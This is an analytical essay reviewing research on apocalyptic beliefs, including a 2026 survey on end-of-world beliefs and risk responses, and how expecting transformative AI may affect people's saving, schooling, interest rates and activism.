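Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9% of respondents in the main survey, or about 407 people, agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. This is far more than the 10% in Pew's 2022 survey, which asked only about Jesus returning.

The figure describes this sample better than it describes the country. The researchers recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people to compare the six groups. Pew Research Center had too few Jews and Muslims to report separately in a survey of more than 10,000 adults, so a survey of 1,409 would have needed to recruit them well beyond their share of the population. Unless the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this, the Muslims' high scores would raise the total. StudyFinds treats the result as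 matching national polls on whether these are the end times, but those polls measure a different belief, since someone can think the end times have begun and still expect to die before they are over.

Younger people generally held stronger end-of-world beliefs than older people. On the question about the respondent's lifetime, some of that difference could arise because younger people have more years left to live. Suppose a 25-year-old with 55 years left and a 70-year-old with 15 both think the world has a 2% chance of ending each year. The younger person should put the chance of seeing the end at about 67%, and the older one at about 26%. Among evangelicals, belief didn't fall with age, and among Muslims it appeared to rise. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether their beliefs changed as they grew older or whether each generation started with different ones.

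### Responses to five kinds of risk

After completing the scale, each person read about one of five classes of global risk, which the researchers took from the World Economic Forum and assigned at random:

- economic, such as a debt crisis or the collapse of supply chains
- environmental, such as natural disasters or a failure to limit climate change
- geopolitical, such as nuclear war
- societal, such as a pandemic
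- technological, such as AI or disinformation

Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme actions against it: devoting 10% of US GDP to the problem, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. The first would cost roughly three times US military spending.

Random assignment kept people from choosing the threat that already worried them most. But the study did not assign end-times beliefs, which participants held beforehand, so it was not an experiment on those beliefs.

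| People who scored higher on | Tended to |
|---|---|
| Closeness | See the risk as more severe and support extreme action more |
| Human cause | See the risk as more severe |
| Divine cause | Support extreme action less |
| Personal control | Tolerate more risk and support extreme action more |
| A positive view of the end | Tolerate more risk and support extreme action more |

It is less clear whether blaming humans was also linked to support for extreme action. Felton says it was, but UBC Psychology attributes that support to people who believed both that the end is near and that humans are causing it. PsyPost links blaming humans only to seeing the risk as more severe.

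Most of this pattern follows from a simple calculation. The gain from preventive action is the size of the danger multiplied by the share of it that the action would remove. Suppose an emergency program would halve the risk of catastrophe. Someone who puts that risk at 60% would expect the program to lower it by 30 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 10% would expect a drop of only 5, so people who think the end is close have more reason to support the program. Someone who believes God has already fixed the outcome would expect the program to remove none of the danger, so it wouldn't seem worth its cost, however near they think the end is. Personal control matters for a similar reason, though believing that one's own actions count isn't quite the same as believing that a government program would work.

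Together, the beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate, according to StudyFinds. Those figures are respectable for a survey of attitudes but leave most of the variation unexplained. Guessing each person's severity rating from all five belief scores, instead of guessing the average, would shrink the typical error by only about 8%.

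Politics probably can't explain the whole relationship between end-of-world beliefs and perceived severity. Political orientation accounted for less than 6% of the variation in the beliefs, so its correlation with them was about 0.24 at most. If politics also had a correlation of 0.5 with perceived severity, it could by itself produce a correlation of about 0.12 between one of the beliefs and severity, which would explain 1.5% of the variation in severity. Five separate links of that size would add up to 7.5%, half of what the researchers found. Politics could matter more for people who read about environmental risks, since Republicans and Democrats disagree so much about climate change. The researchers also adjusted for conservatism and neuroticism, and the beliefs still predicted people's responses.

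A greater difficulty is that closeness and severity overlap. A nonreligious person who expects the world to end soon probably does so because she thinks nuclear war or climate change is a severe threat. Asking her how severe those threats are is then nearly the same as asking how soon she expects the end, and her view of the threats may have caused her belief about the end rather than the reverse. The divine-cause result is more informative, because believing that God will end the world doesn't imply any particular opinion about martial law or public spending. It also plausibly explains why belief in the Second Coming was associated with weaker support for climate policy in 2007, although that survey didn't ask whether God controls the end.

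About 280 people considered technological risks. The results in the table combine all five classes, so they don't establish that the same beliefs predict how people respond to AI. Groups this small would also make the classes difficult to compare. A correlation would have to differ by about 0.17 between the technological group and another group for the difference to be statistically significant. Even a significant difference might not be about AI, because the technological class also included disinformation, and people who want drastic action against false news stories may not be worried about machines.

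### Why would a hopeful believer want drastic action?

People with a positive view of the end of the world were more supportive of extreme action. The calculation that fits the other results predicts the opposite, because preventing a good outcome brings no benefit. These people were also more willing to tolerate the risk, which would normally be a reason to do less about it. The researchers called the result puzzling and found that neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking explained it.

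The puzzle is smaller if hopeful believers distinguish the end they hope for from the disaster in the question. Someone who looks forward to Christ's return doesn't have to welcome a debt crisis. She may tolerate the risk because she expects to get through one, and still think the government should prevent it. Billet similarly attributes the tolerance to hope for what comes afterward and a sense of having a part to play. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on end-times belief and climate attitudes as mixed, but cites research finding that some young evangelicals see the apocalypse more as a chance for renewal than as destruction.

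The result also means that people who expect a bad end were less supportive of extreme action, which seems less strange. Despair could explain it. DW reports that people who feel there is no collective future are less likely to support policies such as higher taxes to reduce emissions. Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change, though his survey did not test that claim.

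Another possibility is that the measure of extreme action recorded a desire for upheaval rather than a wish to prevent disaster. A person who expects a better world to replace this one may like the idea of overthrowing the government for its own sake. Controlling for fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking wouldn't account for that motive, because someone can want the existing order to fall without scoring high on either. Comparing support for the three actions would help separate the two motives. If hopeful believers favor revolution but not the spending, they probably want upheaval more than safety.

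Some respondents tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, so they would appear hopeful, tolerant of risk and in favor of drastic action all at once. This tendency can't explain why belief in a divine cause went with less support, but it could also contribute to the other results.

The historian Matthew Gabriele, who studies medieval apocalyptic thought and was not involved in the survey, also found the result counterintuitive. In Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, he admits he doesn't have a great answer, but his first thought is that belief in a divine plan leads to inaction mainly where people think they can't influence it. Calvinists, who believe in predestination, may see nothing to do. In Catholic and Orthodox traditions, people could hope to hold off the end by supporting an anointed king or leading a moral reform. If he is right, belief in a divine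 cause should reduce support for action much less among people who also score high on personal control.

### Expecting the end without giving up

These results count against the rule that expecting doom makes people apathetic. They also help explain why surveys that ask a single question about the end times can disagree. Suppose scoring high on closeness adds 10 points to a person's support for extreme action, scoring high on divine cause subtracts 10, and having a positive view adds 5. An evangelical who scores high on all three would be 5 points above average. Another who scores high on the last two but average on closeness would be 5 points below. A survey that asked only whether Jesus will return would group them together and could find no effect.

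A University of California, Irvine news release goes further and presents the study as a challenge to the idea that believers have shortened time horizons. In it, Billet says that they "care deeply" about the future. The survey is better evidence that believers aren't apathetic than that their time horizons aren't shortened. In the simple saving model, doubt about the future weakens the case for saving but not for prevention. A woman could therefore want the government to spend 10% of GDP on preventing a nuclear war and still stop paying into her pension because she doubts the war will be prevented.

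Respondents could also endorse extreme measures in the questionnaire without having to pay the tax or live under martial law, and the study didn't observe whether they donated, campaigned or voted for anything. The scale measures what people believe when asked, but not how often they think about it, and a belief that rarely comes to mind may have little influence on daily decisions. Gabriele makes a similar point about medieval Europeans, most of whom were sure the end was coming but still worried about their crops.

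The sample limits how widely the results apply, even for attitudes. The researchers tested the link between beliefs about the end of the world and responses to risk only in the United States, and everyone in the study was nonreligious or belonged to an Abrahamic faith. People who believe in reincarnation or in repeating cycles of time might not see the end of the world as an end in the same sense.

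The survey did not measure saving or schooling. Researchers could test the horizon effect better by asking the same people about their pension contributions and plans for further study, then comparing the answers with their five scores. If expecting the end shortens horizons without causing apathy, people who score high on closeness should save less than otherwise similar people but support prevention more. Emotional valence should also matter, because someone who expects a utopia where nobody needs money has little reason to save, even if she is certain she will be there.

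## What people who expect transformative AI do now

People who expect transformative AI may think it will kill them, make them rich or take their jobs. How much someone should save depends on which of these they expect, so a survey question only about whether AI will transform the world could group people who are saving more with people who have stopped saving. Much of the evidence also concerns workers who fear for their jobs, many of whom may expect the rest of the world to stay much the same.

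### Why AI expectations pull saving both ways

The woman in the simple saving model earns 1 now and 0.5 later, and saves 0.25 when she is sure of the future. If she comes to believe there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone, she saves only about 0.167, because her savings are useful only in the other 80% of cases. A 20% chance of abundance has the same effect if abundance would make her so rich that her savings would add almost nothing to her satisfaction.

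She should do the opposite if the 20% chance is that AI takes her job and cuts her later earnings from 0.5 to zero. She would then have only her savings to live on, so each dollar would matter more to her. She does best where the satisfaction she gives up now equals what she expects to gain later:

1/(1 − *s*) = 0.8/(0.5 + *s*) + 0.2/*s*.

The solution is about 0.345, or 38% more than she would save if her job were safe.

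Investments might also grow quickly during a transformation. If she keeps her job but sees a 20% chance that her savings will multiply tenfold, she saves about 0.33.

| What she expects | Amount she saves |
|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.25 |
| 20% chance of extinction | 0.167 |
| 20% chance of abundance that makes savings irrelevant | 0.167 |
| 20% chance of losing all later earnings | 0.345 |
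| 20% chance that savings multiply tenfold | 0.33 |
| 20% chance of extinction and 20% chance of losing all later earnings | 0.30 |

The last row combines the fear of extinction with the fear of losing her earnings, and the fear of losing her earnings has the larger effect. The chance of extinction would have to reach 40% to bring her saving back down to 0.25. This result depends on how badly off she would be without a job. If a public pension guaranteed her 0.25, a 20% chance of losing her job would raise her saving only to about 0.28, and a 10% chance of extinction would cancel the increase.

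### Saving to own a share of the machines

In the simple model, saving helps the woman cope with losing her job but doesn't affect who gets the money she used to earn. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, by the economist Caleb Maresca, models a world in which saving does affect who gets it. When AI arrives in this model, it replaces all human workers, and their pay goes to whoever controls the AI that does their jobs. Richer households control more of this AI. In the main version, a household with 10% more wealth than average when AI arrives permanently receives 10% more AI labor than average.

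A small change to the simple model shows why this makes people save. Suppose the woman and her neighbors all see a 20% chance that AI will take over their jobs, and that their later earnings, 0.5 per person, will then be divided among them in proportion to their savings. Each of them saves about 0.345, the same as if she expected a takeover to leave her with no earnings, because everything she would then live on depends on her savings. But since her neighbors save 0.345 too, each receives the 0.5 she would have earned anyway. They would all have been better off saving 0.25. Maresca compares the competition in his model to a prisoner's dilemma.

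His full model produces much larger effects. He took the likely arrival dates from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, and assumed that productivity growth would jump from 1.8% a year to 30%. Households initially save around 80% of economic output. When wealth has no influence on who controls AI labor, they consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later.

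Interest rates also rise in the model, from about 3% without the competition to 10% with Cotra's dates and 16% with those from Metaculus. They rise even though everyone is saving so much, because only owning capital, such as machines and buildings, earns a household a share of AI labor. A household that lends its money instead gives up that share, so it wants higher interest in return.

Maresca acknowledges that the saving rates are extreme. Every household in the model starts with the same wealth and believes the same forecasts, which come from people who follow AI closely. The model also leaves out extinction and fixes the total amount of AI labor, so one household can control more of it only if another controls less. If AI systems became cheap and plentiful, or a government gave every household an equal share, households would have much less reason to compete.

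His second paper reached the opposite conclusion about interest rates. According to its abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate is near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes the explanation that people who depend on wages and can't buy risky investments save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", which drives down the return on safe assets. In both papers, people who depend on wages have a reason to save more.

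### Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI

American workers who worry that AI will take their jobs expect to save less. This finding comes from *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston brief by Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026). They used questions added to a nationally representative online survey of about 1,300 household heads and analyzed the answers of people who had jobs in December 2024 and December 2025.

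The proportion of respondents who expected to save a lower share of their earnings over the next year rose from 11% in 2024 to 21% in 2025. Worried workers were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than other workers, after the researchers adjusted for income, demographic traits, work and other factors. The researchers also adjusted for whether each person's saving rate had fallen the year before, which helps separate a response to AI from a long run of bad luck or pessimism.

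The cost of living had a larger effect on expected saving than worry about AI did. In 2025, about 41% of workers said they could no longer afford everything they had bought the year before. Of these, 35% expected to save a lower share, compared with 11% of the rest. When Chapleau and colleagues included affordability in their analysis, the effect of worrying about AI became slightly smaller and less certain, and the effect of affordability was about twice as large. The two problems also reinforced each other. Workers who could afford less but weren't worried about AI were 13 points more likely to expect to save a lower share than workers with neither problem, and the difference was nearly twice as large for workers with both.

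The gap between worried and unworried workers also seems to have shrunk. In 2024, worried workers were roughly 15 points more likely than unworried workers to expect lower saving. In 2025, the gap was only about 5 points. Worried workers' expectations had stayed about the same, but unworried workers had become 10 points more likely to expect lower saving, as they would if higher prices were squeezing everyone's budget.

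These results don't refute the idea of precautionary saving, because people can save for a loss of income only while they still have income to spare. If the woman in the simple model expects to lose a quarter of her earnings now and none later, she saves 0.125, or a sixth of her income instead of a quarter. The survey asked about the next 12 months, and workers who expected to lose their jobs then would have had less to save. Chapleau and colleagues note that some of the worried workers may already have been in financial trouble.

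The survey is a poor test of Maresca's model because of how it defines saving. The researchers describe the saving rate as the share of income that people planned to save "rather than invest or spend". Someone who moved money from a bank account into AI stocks could therefore report saving less while behaving like the households in the model. Respondents may not all have made that distinction, and we can't tell from the survey how many did.

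Only about 10% of respondents in December 2025, at most about 130 people, feared losing their own jobs to AI. Worried men and worried workers over 45 seemed especially likely to expect to save less, but the estimates for these groups depend on even fewer people. The survey also recorded only people's plans, not what they later saved.

The survey didn't ask whether respondents expected AI to transform the world. A translator may fear that AI will replace her and still expect her city, currency and pension to exist in 2060. The 8-point gap is therefore evidence about fear of unemployment and can't show whether people who expect extinction or abundance save less.

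### What bond prices can show about beliefs

Interest rates offer an indirect way to study the same question, because they depend partly on how willing people are to save. Chow and colleagues argue that expecting either rapid growth or extinction should raise interest rates. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later or to die before they can spend the money. Borrowers must then offer higher rates to persuade them to lend.

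In its simplest form, the argument comes from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (*a* × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction.

A real interest rate is one adjusted for inflation, and *a* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With *a* at 1, impatience at 1% a year and expected growth at 2%, the real rate is about 3%. If people become certain of 30% growth, it rises to about 31%. If they instead expect 2% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, it rises to 5%. A high rate therefore wouldn't show whether investors were hopeful or afraid.

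Chow and colleagues tested the argument's claim about growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Long-term real interest rates were higher when people expected more growth. This supports the theory for ordinary differences in growth, but people in these countries have never expected growth of 30% a year. The claim about extinction has weaker support, partly because it relies on the Cold War research on saving that Chow and colleagues call tentative.

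Investors' reactions to AI news don't fit the prediction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields, the yearly returns from buying a bond at its current price, fell and stayed lower for about six weeks. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds.

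The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The researchers compared the changes with those around randomly chosen dates in the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds, the result was statistically significant over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release (*p* = 0.039), but not over 30 days (*p* = 0.132). A second method, which allows for one company's release prompting another's, gave weaker results for both windows.

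Andrews and Farboodi also used Metaculus forecasts to separate releases that made artificial general intelligence seem closer from those that made it seem further away. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases in the first group. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should have risen if those releases had made investors think explosive growth or extinction was more likely.

Taken literally, a simple version of the model implies that the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Other explanations for the lower yields are at least as plausible. AI might enrich shareholders while worsening the prospects of households that buy safe bonds, or shift money to wealthy people who save most of what they earn. It might also improve the government's finances and make its bonds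 safer. In each case, investors could expect faster growth and still accept lower yields.

The researchers conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their results support the claim that AI news affects investors more strongly than the claim that investors expect a transformation. A change of 0.05 points in yearly growth is small enough to come from an ordinary technology, and AI could affect bonds just by changing profits, wages or tax revenue.

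The cumulative effects are also hard to believe. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) calculates from an earlier version of the Andrews and Farboodi estimates that releases in 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points. Under the asset-pricing model, the yearly chance of "bliss or doom" would have fallen by 3 percentage points. Investors would therefore have to have started with a yearly chance of at least 3%, or at least 60% over thirty years. The typical bond investor is unlikely to have believed that at the start of 2023.

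Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47 models, 23 of them open-weight. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around releases of closed models, as in the original study, but rose by about the same amount around open-weight releases, so the two effects nearly canceled out. Progress toward transformative AI can't easily explain these opposite movements, because both kinds of model use similar technology and forecasts for artificial general intelligence shifted in similar ways around both. Investors may care more about who will profit from AI, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

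Even a reliable estimate would describe investors collectively and give more weight to those with more money. People who expect transformative AI could stop saving without visibly affecting interest rates if they were few or not very rich. In March 2026, Basil Halperin, one of Chow's coauthors, discussed why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth were not yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). One possible reason is that few people hold those expectations. Another comes from Maresca's second model, in which rates could stay low even if most people held them.

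### People who say they have stopped saving for retirement

Some people who expect transformative AI report the horizon effect. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, and coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares has stopped contributing to his 401(k), a US workplace retirement account. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. According to TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026), he described his decision in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic.

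Soares's decision to stop contributing to his 401(k) is consistent with those odds. An even chance of extinction within ten years is about 6.7% a year, and at that rate humanity has only a one-in-eight chance of lasting thirty years. The woman in the simple model stops saving when she gives the future less than an even chance. But Soares stopped a decade ago, and his odds today don't show what he believed then. He could also have other savings.

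Soares is an unusual case because he warns about AI for a living. Acting on a warning makes it more credible, which gives advocates a reason to mention such decisions in public and reporters a reason to write about them. Someone who shares his view but still pays into a pension is less likely to make the news.

People who discuss AI online disagree about whether to save. On November 18, 2026, Annapurna (2026) posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on LessWrong, a forum where many users expect transformative AI soon. By early the next day, the post had two replies, both against stopping. One commenter was trying to be more careful with money to get through the strange times they expected, and argued that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%.

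Whether that plan should include saving depends on what else the person will have to live on. At a 20% chance of survival, the woman who expects to earn 0.5 later saves nothing. If she expected to earn nothing later, she would still save about 0.167, a third of what she would save if sure of surviving.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* is a draft post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users discuss how to do the most good. It suggests estimating the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before retirement and saving that percentage of the normal amount. Someone who puts that chance at 80% would save 0.20 instead of 0.25. This is between the amounts the simple model gives for a 20% chance of extinction (0.167) and a 20% chance of losing all later earnings (0.345). The author makes exceptions for people whose jobs AI may soon automate and for those whose employers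 match their contributions.

Expecting transformative AI can also lengthen the future people plan for. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* advises people in their thirties or younger to avoid risks such as riding motorcycles, because medical advances may let survivors live far longer than people do today. Yet it also advises them to spend most of their money now instead of waiting until after 2050, since AI may by then have made them rich or killed them.

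These posts are evidence of how some people reason, but they can't show how many have changed how they save. People who have made an unusual decision may be more willing to write about it, or less willing if they expect ridicule. Authors also may not follow their own advice, and one who recommends spending now may still have a pension.

### Musk's advice and the economists' replies

Elon Musk gave the best-known advice against saving in January 2026, when he told listeners to the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (2026), Musk expects AI and robots to provide everyone with whatever goods, services and medical care they want. In a longer version of the quotation, published by HousingWire, he said saving will be irrelevant "if any of the things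 that we said are true". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent endorsed the prediction in July, according to Raw Story's *Treasury Secretary claims Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026).

Allison Schrager, an economics columnist, replied that people save because they don't know what will happen. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager 2026), she writes that she is optimistic about AI and owns shares in an index fund. But she expects some disruption along the way, and argues that people would need to save even in the best case. She concedes that saving would be pointless if AI killed everyone, but doesn't think anyone should plan a retirement around that possibility.

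Her argument is strongest for people who would have little to live on if the abundance never arrived. Suppose the woman in the simple model follows Musk's advice and saves nothing. If she then earns 0.5, as she originally expected, she has to live on half of what she spent before. If she loses her job, she has nothing. Someone who saves 0.25 and does become rich has only given up some spending in earlier years.

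The Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu suggested that Musk show he believed his own prediction by pledging to give his fortune of about $1 trillion to charity by 2036, since money would no longer matter by then (Fortune, 2026). The proposal resembles the 2011 experiment in which Camping's followers turned down money payable after the predicted Rapture. If Musk were certain that money would be worthless from 2036 onward, he would expect the pledge to cost him nothing, though it would cost him a great deal if he were wrong. A refusal would be harder to interpret than the followers' choices, because Musk might want to keep control of his companies even if he had no use for the money.

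None of these exchanges shows whether ordinary people have taken Musk's advice, and many save little anyway. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had emergency savings to cover three months of expenses. A study of saving among people who expect abundance would need to separate those who stopped saving because of AI from those who never had money to save.

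### Whether education still seems worth it

A worker who expects AI to replace lawyers has good reason to save more and no reason to go to law school, while expecting extinction weakens the reasons for doing either.

Expecting transformative AI can change how parents plan for their children. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) includes an interview with Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife, Sharon. They were not saving for college for their two children, aged 8 and 6, because they expected AI to become smarter than most people. "Our kids aren't going to college," Sharon said. The Korineks expected their children to have a future in which a degree would not be useful. The money they would have saved helped pay for an extra vacation.

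The same story mentions Josh Clymer, who was likely to drop out of Columbia University even though he admitted that he might be wrong to expect an AI revolution. Everyone else the reporter interviewed who expected one admitted the same.

A student needs to be quite confident that AI will make a degree worthless before leaving makes financial sense. The degree described earlier costs five years of a high school graduate's pay and then raises earnings by half of that pay for 40 years, which adds up to 20 years' pay without AI. If the student sees an even chance that AI will eliminate the advantage by the time she graduates, her expected extra earnings are still 10 years' pay, twice what the degree costs. She would break even at a 75% chance, ignoring interest.

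A yearly risk of extinction can have the same effect. At Soares's odds, the degree would no longer be worth the money. A student who doesn't believe the world is about to end might also leave because the next few years seem especially valuable, either for earning wages before AI takes the available jobs or for working on AI itself.

Changing majors because of AI is weak evidence that students expect a shorter future. A student who gives up programming for nursing is still spending years learning a skill, and must expect nurses to earn a living after she graduates. Counting such students would measure how AI affects their choice of career. If anything, choosing a long course of study suggests that they expect to be around to use it.

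Total enrollment is an even less precise guide, because it also depends on tuition, the job market and the number of young people. To isolate the effect of expecting transformation, researchers would need to ask students when they expect it and what they think will happen to their earnings and their lives. They could then follow them to see who finishes a degree. Students who expect extinction should make different choices from those who expect only their chosen occupation to disappear, but a question about whether AI has affected their plans would group them together.

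### Donating and campaigning instead of saving

Soares stopped contributing to his retirement account, but he still tries to prevent the catastrophe he expects, as the antinuclear activists of the 1980s did. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* also recommends shifting from saving to action. It suggests that readers donate much of the money they no longer put toward retirement while it can still make a difference, and the causes it lists include animal welfare and global poverty as well as reducing the risk of extinction. Some of Camping's followers likewise gave away retirement savings to pay for billboards.

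Expecting the end can also affect which causes people support. A commenter on the same post pointed out that some animal welfare campaigns persuade companies to make changes by a date many years away, and that these campaigns look less useful to someone who expects transformative AI before then. In charity, this horizon effect would move donations from slow projects to fast ones without necessarily reducing the total.

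People who fear poverty may also have reasons to campaign. One reply to Annapurna argued that people should respond to the prospect of AI creating a permanent underclass by trying to prevent it, or at least to stay out of it themselves, and that the prospect gives them no reason to save less. Saving helps only with staying out of it. A worker who wanted to protect everyone's wages would have to support a union, a law or a candidate, and might have no interest in campaigns about extinction.

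None of these accounts can show who joins AI campaigns or whether people join because of their beliefs. A person who works for an organization like Soares's probably thought the danger was serious before joining, and may become more convinced after years of discussing it with colleagues. The best test would follow people who expect transformative AI but haven't joined a campaign, and record how likely they think catastrophe is, whether they think they can help prevent it, and whether they fear for their own jobs. If AI activism resembles antinuclear activism, whether people think they can help should predict who joins better than how likely they think catastrophe is.

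## Which findings carry over to people expecting transformative AI

People who expect transformative AI have something in common with every group described so far, but they differ widely from one another. A finding is more likely to apply to them if it depends on a trait they share with the group studied, such as having no exact date in mind, than on one they lack, such as belonging to a church that discourages college.

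| | Camping's followers | Undated religious belief | Fear of nuclear war | Expecting transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 21, 2011 | None | None | Usually a range of years |
| Certainty | Near-total | Sure of the end, unsure when | Often a third to a half | From a slim chance to near-total |
| Cause | God | God | Governments | Companies and governments |
| Perceived control | None over the date | Usually little | Little, except among activists | Varies widely |
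| What follows | Heaven for some, destruction for the rest | A better world for the saved | Death or ruin | Extinction, abundance or lost jobs |
| Close group enforcing the belief | No | Often a church | No | Rarely, though some share a workplace or forum |

### Prophesied dates and forecast ranges

Camping's followers turned down as much as $500 because they were nearly certain money would be worthless after a particular Saturday. That result applies only to people who are equally sure of a date, and few people are that sure of their AI forecasts. Everyone Marketplace interviewed in 2023 who expected an AI revolution admitted they might be wrong.

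Ordinary uncertainty makes a large difference to the choice. The typical Adventist in the 2011 experiment wanted $7 in four weeks to give up $5 today. Someone equally patient who saw an even chance that AI would make money worthless within those four weeks, which is far more extreme than a typical forecast, would want $14. If she saw an even chance within ten years, she would want about $7.04.

But people can become more certain over time. Augenblick and colleagues recount that Camping did not claim to be sure of the 1994 date he suggested in his 1992 book, but later said there was "no longer any question" about May 21, 2011. His followers became nearly certain too, although the researchers say the group had remarkably little social cohesion. People who read AI forecasts alone could therefore become just as certain without a congregation. They still might not refuse the $500, because many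 expect money to be worth more after the transformation.

The Adventists showed ordinary patience over four weeks, and this finding should carry over well because it follows from arithmetic that applies to any undated belief. If the end has even odds of coming within ten years, a payment due in one year keeps about 93% of its value, while one due in thirty years keeps only 12.5%. Because near-term payoffs keep most of their value, expecting transformative AI should also do little harm to everyday cooperation.

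This arithmetic also undercuts the common accusation that people who forecast doom from AI are insincere. Ball (2026), in *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity*, writes that none of them have changed how they live. He offers no data, and Nate Soares, who stopped contributing to his retirement account, is a counterexample. But even if most of them do live as they did ten years ago, people who expect doom at no particular date would have little reason to change their rent, work or holidays, so whether they still save for a pension would be a better test.

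### Saving when the threat could also make people rich

Fear of nuclear war is the closest comparison for how fear of AI might affect saving. In both cases, people fear a human-caused disaster that could kill them and their heirs at a time nobody can predict. In the 1990 survey by Russett and Slemrod, Americans who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. People who mainly expect AI to cause extinction probably save less too. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the Cold War estimates varied widely and the largest were too large to believe.

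People did not expect nuclear war to bring abundance, or to take their jobs while the rest of the economy kept running. AI could do either, and expecting these outcomes can hide the effect of fearing extinction. In the simple saving model, a 20% chance of extinction lowers a woman's saving from 0.25 to 0.167, while a 20% chance of losing all later earnings raises it to 0.345. If half the women in a group expected the first and half expected the second, their average saving would be 0.256. A researcher who asked only whether they expected transformative AI would find that they saved almost the same amount on average as other people, even though each woman had changed her saving by a third or more.

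Real workers may not behave as the model predicts. Chapleau and colleagues found that workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI expected to save less, possibly because some were already short of money. So people who mainly fear extinction are the only group for whom the evidence supports a prediction about saving, and even that prediction rests on one small survey and some unreliable comparisons between years and countries.

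### Schooling without a church's advice

The gap in degrees between Jehovah's Witnesses and Adventists is weak evidence of how much schooling people who expect transformative AI will complete. Much of the gap comes from who joins the Witnesses, how poor their families are and what their leaders used to say about college. No AI organization has the authority over families that Witness leaders have, but a child whose parents think college will soon be pointless could still lose their support, much as some young Witnesses did.

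Health research is a better guide. People who carry the mutation for Huntington's disease complete less education, and because the disease ends careers before it kills, their situation partly resembles that of a student who expects AI to end her career early. The effect could be smaller for her if she can retrain, or larger if she expects AI to take over her next occupation too. The finding that people study less when they expect less time to use their skills should therefore carry over, but the measured size of the effect should not.

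Expecting a transformation may also change what kind of course people want. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), a study by a scholar of religion, describes the opening of Singularity University, a California school built around the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines will soon surpass people. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate program, which lasted nine weeks, and executives could take a ten-day course. The horizon effect would favor short courses, because students can use what they learn almost at once. But many of the applicants may already have had long degrees, and nobody recorded whether any of them gave up a long degree to attend.

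### Climate policy and other slow problems

In 2007, people who believed in the Second Coming supported climate policy less than people who didn't, but the gap shouldn't be the same size between people who do and don't expect transformative AI. It partly reflected believers' distrust of government, doubts about climate science and conservative religious identity, and a person can expect transformative AI without any of these.

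The reasoning behind the gap could carry over, depending on how soon people expect the transformation. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a paper by a philosophy and religious studies student, argues that the philosopher Toby Ord's ranking of risks in his book *The Precipice* plays down the climate crisis, much as some evangelicals do when they expect the world to end first. Ord gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and climate change a 0.1% chance.

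Ord's odds are too low to shorten anyone's time horizon by much. If the 10% is spread evenly over the century, a climate benefit due in fifty years loses only about 5% of its value. Someone who accepts his figures might still give less to climate campaigns because AI looks like the bigger danger, but they would be choosing between two ways of protecting the future. At even odds of extinction within ten years, the same benefit would keep only about 3% of its value.

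Optimists have a different reason to neglect the climate. Geraci notes that people who expect machines to save humanity often think future technology will solve today's practical and ethical problems. In 2010 he left open whether such beliefs would weaken environmental movements. A survey would need to separate people who think the climate won't matter from people who think AI will fix it, since only the first group doubts there will be a future.

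### Human cause and the chance to act

The link between perceived control and action is likely to carry over, because people build AI and can at least in principle stop building it or build it differently. Antinuclear activists stood out mainly for their belief that citizens could prevent a war. In the 2026 survey by Billet, White and colleagues, people who felt they had some control over the end were more willing to support extreme action against global risks, while those who thought God would cause it were less willing.

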